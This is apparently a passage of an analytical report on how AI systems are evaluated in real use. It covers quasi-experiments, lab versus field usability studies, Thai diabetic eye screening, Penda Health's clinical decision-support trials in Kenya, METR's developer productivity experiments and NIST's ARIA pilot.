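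When random assignment is impossible, a quasi-experiment, in which something other than chance decides who gets the system, may help. For example, on-time claims might rise from 60% to 70% at a branch that introduces the chatbot, and from 58% to 66% at a similar branch that does not. Subtracting the second branch's rise of 8 points from the first's 10 leaves an estimated effect of 2 points. This estimate depends on the assumption that both branches would have improved equally without the chatbot. The estimate would be wrong if, for instance, a simpler claim form helped one branch more than the other.

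FRAME's founders know about this problem. The white paper lists quasi-experiments among its methods, and Schwartz and colleagues say that comparison groups can strengthen internal validity. But the table has no row for internal validity, and the sandbox, as described, has no group that does the same tasks without AI. Adding such a group would be fairly easy, since FRAME already controls the tasks and could assign panelists at random.

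Evaluators of other tools have often left the same gap. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, analysed 37 publications about 27 tools, such as checklists and documentation templates, meant to help people develop AI more responsibly. Most of the evaluations were small laboratory studies of usability, or how easily people could use the tool. They seldom examined effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as the extent to which researchers can establish that using a tool in a given context causes the desired outcome. A template could be easy to fill in without changing the AI system it describes. Similarly, the benefits chatbot could be easy to use without causing the desired outcome, and even detailed records of how claimants used it would not rule that out.

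### Whom the panels represent

Large and varied panels help external validity because they can reveal that a system works for some groups and not for others. They also supply the success rate for each group, which is needed to reweight the result for a new population. A laboratory study of twenty students can do neither. But a varied panel is not necessarily representative. For example, the average from a panel with equal numbers from ten occupations does not describe any real workforce.

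CIRCLE covers sampling in more detail than the white paper. It recommends recruiting extra people who do not use AI, so that results do not describe only enthusiasts, and then giving these non-users' responses more weight. The added weight can easily overcorrect. Suppose 40% of the office's claimants never use chatbots, but 60% of the recruited panel never do. To match the office, each non-user should count as 40/60, or about 0.67, of a person, and each chatbot user as 60/40, or 1.5. Non-users should get extra weight only if they are still under-represented after the extra recruitment. Evaluators therefore need to define the target population and know its make-up before they choose the weights.

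A remote panel will also tend to miss claimants who have no internet connection or no patience for studies, and these may be the people the office most needs to know about. Specialised panels should reduce this problem for occupations such as nursing, where an evaluator can list the relevant workplaces and sample from them.

FRAME hopes to run standing panels on a regular schedule, like large public opinion surveys, which would make results comparable over time. But someone who has completed fifteen AI scenarios is no longer a beginner, so a panel recruited to represent first-time users will gradually stop representing them unless FRAME keeps replacing its members.

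### Indicators without formulas

Schwartz and Waters do not yet give formulas for any of FRAME's six families of indicators, so two teams could follow its plan and report different numbers from the same sessions. They say this is deliberate, because real settings vary so much that each measure needs repeated validation, and they intend to publish formulas as they validate them. Waiting is better than publishing untested formulas, but without the formulas, outsiders cannot yet judge whether the indicators measure what their names suggest.

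"User entropy" is an example. In information theory, entropy measures variety precisely, as the sum of −p log₂ p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. If people used the chatbot in four equally common ways, the entropy would be 2 bits. If 97% of officials at one branch accepted drafts unread and 1% did each of three other things, the entropy would be about 0.24 bits. It would be the same at a branch where 97% checked every draft and the rest were split in the same way. The office would consider the first branch alarming and the second admirable, so if FRAME adopted this formula, it would still have to report which behaviour was common. The figure would also change if raters split "checking" into two categories.

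Schwartz and Waters want their indicators to encourage learning and not to become new targets for optimisation. But once FRAME publishes the indicators, vendors could tune their products to them, as they might to a benchmark. A vendor could reduce a chatbot's recorded "abandonment" by making the conversation harder to leave.

### Nurses in a laboratory and on a ward

Mobile-device researchers have run the most direct tests of the general claim that observing people in the real setting reveals more. Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues (*Is it Worth the Hassle?*, 2004) evaluated a handheld patient record for nurses that changed what it displayed according to the nurse's location. Six nurses used it in a laboratory and six used it on a hospital ward in Frederikshavn, Denmark. Both groups were real users, so the comparison concerns what the real setting adds.

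The laboratory was a copy of a ward, with two furnished rooms, a connecting hallway and three students playing patients. Nurses there did set tasks and explained their thinking aloud. On the real ward, the nurses did their usual morning work with real patients, while a researcher asked questions in the hallway. In both places, a tiny camera clipped to the device recorded its screen. Trained evaluators then watched about six hours of video and listed every usability problem they saw.

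| | Laboratory | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Critical problems (8 in all) | 8 | 7 |
| Serious problems (19 in all) | 18 | 10 |
| Cosmetic problems (10 in all) | 10 | 6 |
| All problems (37) | 36 | 23 |
| Person-hours spent | 34 | 65 |

The laboratory sessions found nearly all the problems in about half the time. The only problem unique to the ward was that some nurses were unsure whether the system had saved their data correctly. Kjeldskov and colleagues linked this to the seriousness of real hospital work, where errors can endanger patients, and took it as a sign that the laboratory was somewhat unrealistic. But they concluded that the ward added very little.

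Some of the difference came from what the nurses happened to do. None of the nurses on the ward used the device's note-taking feature, so its faults could not appear there. Laboratory sessions also lasted longer, 20 to 40 minutes compared with an average of 15 on the ward. Chance also matters with only six nurses. A problem that affects one nurse in ten has about a 47% chance of appearing at least once in a group that size (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47).

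Counting problems also gives equal weight to a fault that nobody would meet at work and one that everybody would. Only the laboratory nurses chose to use the device's pen, and most of them had trouble finding somewhere to put it between tasks. The ward nurses used their fingers. The device's automatic display changes confused all six nurses on the ward but only one in the laboratory. This problem counts once in each setting's total, so the totals hide what may be the most important difference between the two settings. Kjeldskov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how many of the extra laboratory problems would trouble a nurse in practice.

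Earlier fieldwork also accounted for some of the laboratory's success. The researchers had based its tasks on a study of a hospital ward, so they already knew what nurses did each morning. They suggested that time in the field might be better spent learning what to design than testing the finished product.

### Ten years of replies

In 2007, Yvonne Rogers and colleagues replied in *Why It's Worth the Hassle* that laboratory measures miss the complexity of the places where people use technology. They found, for example, that even the time of year could significantly affect people's experience of a device. Designers can simulate winter in a laboratory only if they suspect that it matters. This is a strong argument for going into the field, and counting the problems found by people who already knew the setting does not rebut it.

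In *Was it Worth the Hassle?*, Kjeldskov and Skov (2014), two of the original researchers, reviewed the debate they had started. They read 153 publications that cited the earlier paper. Of these, 16 compared laboratory and field evaluations in new experiments, and none repeated the original study. Several found that a well-run laboratory test could identify many of the problems found in the field. In one of them, with 20 people in each setting, both settings revealed the same number of problems and the field tests took twice as long. Another study found additional problems when people used a phone on a train instead of at a table.

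The studies differed on what counted as the field, which could be a city centre at rush hour, a sports stadium or the area just outside the researchers' building. The fieldwork that one paper's title describes as worth the hassle took place under controlled conditions in a warehouse at a technical school. Kjeldskov and Skov point out that this setting closely resembled their own laboratory. If we classify both as recreated settings, the two studies' findings are fairly consistent. Testing in a recreated warehouse revealed more than testing at a table in a room, and testing in a recreated ward revealed about as much as testing in a real one. This is only a plausible reading, because the systems and participants differed.

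This favours FRAME's decision to recreate workflows more than its description of the result as *in situ*. The sandbox is more like the Danish laboratory than the ward, and it lacks the laboratory's beds and hallway. A remote panel might work well for tasks people normally do alone at a screen, such as drafting a letter. It is less likely to show what happens when an official with a queue of claimants shares a computer with two colleagues.

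Kjeldskov and Skov concluded that researchers should stop asking whether to go into the field and ask when and how. They also came to doubt the measure they had used in 2004. They thought that by 2014 most designers could make a usable mobile screen, and that the harder problem was making a device that fitted into people's lives. To study that, they wanted long studies in uncontrolled places, and they warned against "half-tame" fieldwork. One of the few examples they found followed 30 police officers who used a notification system for four months. Both men had an interest in showing that the debate had been worthwhile, but they later conceded a good deal to their critics.

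Current disputes about AI evaluation resemble the problem described in 2014 more than the one studied in 2004. People can easily type a question into a chatbot, but a fifteen-minute session, on a ward or anywhere else, will not show whether officials stop learning the rules because they can always ask it.

### What realism costs

Longer and more realistic studies are expensive, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge. They need specialists from several disciplines, protection for participants and much more time than running a script. FRAME proposes sharing the cost by maintaining panels that many organisations can use. That makes sense for common tasks such as writing and searching, but the more institutions share a scenario, the less it will resemble conditions at any one of them. FRAME eventually aims to use the panels' data to build simulated users, or "digital twins". These would be faster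 still, but they would inherit any gaps in the panels and need new checks whenever people's habits changed.

Privacy limits what observers can record in the places where they would learn most. At the Danish hospital, the researchers were not allowed to film patients, so on the ward they had only the close-up view of the device. *A Field Laboratory for Evaluating in Situ* adds that in the field it is hard to capture key moments and to apply established techniques, such as asking people to think aloud. A claimant discussing debts or an illness may reasonably refuse to be observed. If those who refuse tend to have the most complicated cases, the observer will get too favorable a picture.

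Researchers often have to give up some control for realism, but they can control who receives a system without controlling how people use it. The benefits office could choose five of its ten branches at random, introduce the chatbot there first, and let people use or ignore it. It could then use its ordinary records to compare missed payments between the two groups of branches, without reading anyone's conversations. With only ten branches, it would probably detect only a large effect. The records also wouldn't show why some claimants gave up, so someone would still need to sit with a few of them, with their permission, and watch.

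## Studies of AI systems in use: results and limits

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. Thailand's health ministry set a goal of screening 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Google had developed a deep-learning system that could check the images for signs of disease during the visit, and the company equipped eleven clinics to try it.

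For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses who used the system. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes their findings from eight months of visits. Nurses often had to take photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed results for other patients. Patients who left without a result might have to visit a specialist on another day, which was hard for those who couldn't easily travel or take time off work.

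A test that scores only the images a system grades leaves out patients whose images it rejects. If a system rejects 20% of images and grades 95% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct result to 0.8 × 95% = 76% of patients. Evaluators could have included poor photographs in a test on a computer. *The proof of the pudding* (Cabitza and Zeitoun, 2019) had already reported that Google's researchers had trained the system on clear images and were struggling to make it work with worse ones at an Indian hospital. But evaluators had to visit the clinics to learn how often Thai nurses would take such photographs and how a rejection would affect the patient.

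*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a study of the system in the same country, with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Almost a third of patients received a referral, some only because their images were ungradable or their eyesight was poor, so the accuracy figure does not show how many travelled unnecessarily. A 2022 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, noted that slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solutions.

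The observations included no comparison clinics, so they are weak evidence about whether the system improved on the old service. The old service had faults too, as Beede and colleagues found that nurses differed in how well they could assess the photographs themselves. The rejection rate may be quite different in a clinic with a dark room and a better camera, though any clinic can check its own lighting and connection before it buys such a system.

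Researchers can find some of what a test leaves out by asking professionals, without going into the field. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, had ten dental specialists diagnose mouth lesions from images with an AI system's help. A senior clinician objected that with a real patient he would also consider age, smoking and braces. Participants said they would consult such a tool mainly on difficult cases, whereas the experiment gave them one case after another. An uninterrupted series of cases may itself encourage overreliance on AI, so laboratory studies could overstate this problem. Such interviews cost little, but the specialists could mention only the differences they were aware of.

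### When the job changes

A test with set tasks can't show whether people take on different tasks once they have the tool. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, their white paper on FRAME, Schwartz and Waters (2026) cite a recent field study of generative AI in a workplace where this happened. Employees expanded the scope of their jobs and juggled several AI-assisted tasks, and their work became more intense and fragmented. Managers who had only benchmark scores might have expected employees to save time.

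Suppose the chatbot lets an official in the benefits office draft a letter in 20 minutes instead of 40, so her manager also asks her to maintain the office's web pages. A test of letter-writing would correctly show that the chatbot halves drafting time, even though her working day is now longer. Whether this is bad depends on whether the web pages were worth having and who maintained them before.

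Schwartz and Waters count the study as contextual knowledge of one workplace. Because the study had no comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the extra work came from AI and how much from other causes, such as a busy year.

### Medical errors and patients' recovery in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at important points in a visit, such as after the officer enters a diagnosis. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer may ignore, and a red warning blocks the record until the officer acknowledges it.

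*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the officers within each clinic, and 57 with the tool and 49 without it took part. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors judged the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows the results after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

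| Kind of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the tool reduced treatment errors from about 57% of visits to about half.

A test of GPT-4o's advice could not have predicted this result, because the advice had little effect at first. Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that answers often came too late to be useful, because the software slowed down when many people used it at once. This had not happened in earlier testing. Penda fixed the delay, but clinicians were also leaving many red warnings unresolved, so it began a campaign that appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with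 an unresolved red warning then fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group, where the system recorded warnings without displaying them. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance. The later reduction of 12.7% was the effect of the tool and the campaign together, so a clinic that bought only the software should expect a smaller one.

The doctors judged written records, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some apparent errors may have disappeared because officers recorded more of what they already did. Longer notes can't easily explain the whole reduction, since the doctors also found fewer wrong prescriptions. The doctors often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect. When GPT-4.1 judged the records instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%. Korom and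 colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, acknowledge that this larger figure may arise because a language model had already shaped the notes.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better. In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

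*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a larger randomised trial of patients' outcomes, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

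After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the researchers randomised officers, who saw different numbers of patients at different clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. An invented example shows how such an imbalance can reverse a comparison.

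| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where patients are less likely to recover, with or without it. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate was very uncertain.

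In the trial, records were again better when officers used the tool, and experts were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Experts rated about 92% of a sample of red warnings as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of them.

A tool can reduce errors while recovery rates stay similar, because most patients in primary care get better even after a mistake. Suppose the tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the first study suggests, and one in fifty of those errors would have led to treatment failure. It would then prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues' trial could not have detected such a small benefit, since its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. They estimate that a trial would need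 more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

Two weeks may also be too short for the trial's main outcome to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had missed it, the child might still have seemed well 14 days later, and the visit would have counted as a success. One case can't show how often this happens.

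The two studies have good internal validity for a comparison made during ordinary care, though officers who shared a clinic could pass on what they had learned. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some officers in its control group may already have learned from the tool. Both studies are weaker evidence about other health services. Penda already had electronic records and regular audits. A clinic with more room for improvement might benefit more, but it might also lack the staff to get people to use the tool.

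### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, randomised tasks instead of people. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they planned to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

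Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20% of the time. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found large gains, including a 56% speed-up when developers built a basic web server. METR's developers had less to gain because they already knew their projects well. The projects were also large, with many unwritten expectations about good code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major changes to the ones they accepted. In preliminary tests, AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. A benchmark that only checks whether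 the code runs would not measure this extra work.

As Becker and colleagues warned, the result is not good evidence about people starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code. They also thought that more reliable AI might speed up even the developers they had studied. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to test this, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks.

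| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers these newer figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to give up AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusal more common.

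Suppose a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI. AI would cut the time for half of it by 60% and make no difference to the rest. With AI, all of it would take 50 × 0.4 + 50 = 70 hours, a saving of 30%. But if she holds back four-fifths of the tasks that AI would speed up, for fear of having to do them by hand, she submits 10 hours of those tasks and all 50 hours of the others. With AI, these would take 10 × 0.4 + 50 = 54 hours instead of 60, a saving of only 10%.

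Random assignment does not remove the bias that arises when a participant holds back some of her tasks. It gives the right answer for the tasks she submitted, but the researchers want to know about all her work. They could reweight the results if they knew how much work of each kind she had held back, but tasks that nobody submits leave no record. The same bias arises when the people who benefit most refuse to take part. The confidence intervals don't account for this error either.

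Some problems also affected internal validity. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

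An estimate of time saved can also exaggerate the benefit. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks makes the average time saving look too small. But if he would never have spent 20 hours on one of them, finishing it was worth less than 20 hours of his time, so the benefit of using AI was less than 18 hours. For this reason, METR warns that differences in time may not represent differences in value.

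METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its experiment as very weak evidence of how much. It is considering a shorter, better-paid experiment, which might persuade more people to accept the restriction. It is also considering giving everyone fixed tasks so that nobody can hold any back, but this would lose the realism that made the first study valuable. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would reduce the selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

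METR has also used a survey, which is easier to run than an experiment. Technical workers surveyed in early 2026 estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. The survey could include people who would never join the experiment, but their estimates may be unreliable, since METR's first group of developers were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

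The benefits office could largely avoid this problem by running its randomised trial across branches before officials come to depend on the chatbot. If it waited a year, the officials who benefit most might refuse to be in a comparison group.

### Three levels of testing at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to combine several kinds of test in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which Schwartz and Waters helped design before they founded FRAME. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms what a system is claimed to do, red teaming stresses it, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report on the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

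The pilot used three scenarios. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another had to plan meals around dietary needs, and a third had to plan travel. In model testing, each received a few fixed prompts. The meal planner, for example, was asked for hamburger and hot dog recipes for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. Field testers imagined that they wanted, for example, to plan a meal or a trip, and chatted with the application until they had what they needed.

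The scenarios were proxies for more serious risks. Plot spoilers, for instance, stood in for private or dangerous information. NIST's design document places the field tests in "pseudo-real world conditions". Testers said afterwards how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but the questionnaire did not establish whether they did.

Trained annotators answered questions about the conversations, and red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean greater risk, and combined them in a "measurement tree". NIST (2025) gives three examples.

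| | Application A: travel | Application B: television | Application C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Fixed prompts made the travel and television applications look safer than the other levels of testing did, but made the meal planner look riskier. One possible reason is that the meal prompts were unusually demanding. They included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs with "the more raw, the better", which few field testers are likely to have made. A test without users can therefore make a system look either better or worse than it does in use. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each concerns a different application and task.

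In the published numbers, the overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores. The score for each of the two levels with human testers is the average of an annotators' score and a testers' score. For the television application, the field testing score was (3.58 + 5.00) ÷ 2 = 4.29.

The testers' score of 5.00 is the median of five questionnaire items, which scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, whereas the annotators' scores are means. If NIST had used the mean for testers too, their score would have been 3.33 and field testing would have scored about 3.46. Red teaming, at 3.55, would then have set the overall score and replaced field testing as the kind of test that appears to have found the greatest risk.

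The highest score is useful for checking whether any test found a serious problem, but it is a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary use because red teamers cause failures deliberately.

The pilot is better evidence that NIST can collect all three kinds of data than that the combined score predicts anything. In 111 of 741 initial judgements, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. NIST plans to add estimates of uncertainty and to consider giving some indicators more weight. It has not yet compared the scores with what happens when people use these applications in their own lives.

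### How long results last and whom they leave out

Cabitza and Zeitoun argued in 2019 that a study at a single facility is not enough to validate medical AI. They cited a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, only 6% of which had tested their systems on external data. Penda's studies covered many clinics, but all the clinics belonged to one company. The comparative studies were also limited by how long they followed people and how old their data were when the results appeared, as the next table shows.

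| Study | Data collected | Results published | Length of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda, first study | January to April 2025 | July 2025 | 8 days |
| Penda, randomised trial | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | 14 days |
| METR, first experiment | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Until the task was finished |
| METR, second experiment | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Until the task was finished |

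Because Agweyu and colleagues tested a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, they call their results a "temporal benchmark". Some findings should last longer than others. A newer model may give better advice, but clinicians can still ignore it, and a slow connection will delay it just as much. METR's estimate of a 19% slowdown depended far more than these problems do on what AI could do in early 2025.

Short follow-up makes it especially hard to tell whether people lose skills. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first assessment included a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the warnings, and hardly changed among the others. This suggests that officers were learning from the tool, at least over eleven weeks. Agweyu and colleagues worry that long reliance on it could have the opposite effect. To find out, researchers would have to take the tool away from some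 officers after a year or two and see how they did without it. By then the officers might refuse, as METR's developers did.

The studies also measured little of what happens to people who never use the tool themselves. The two Penda studies are an exception because they followed patients. But in the first, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those rates, an officer who saw patients continuously for eight hours would see about 29 instead of 37, and neither figure includes patients who gave up waiting. In the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the slowdown may have been temporary.

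METR counted the time developers spent on their own tasks, including changes they made after a colleague reviewed the code, but not the colleague's time. In the first experiment, developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, when they could use AI, and someone else usually had to read them.
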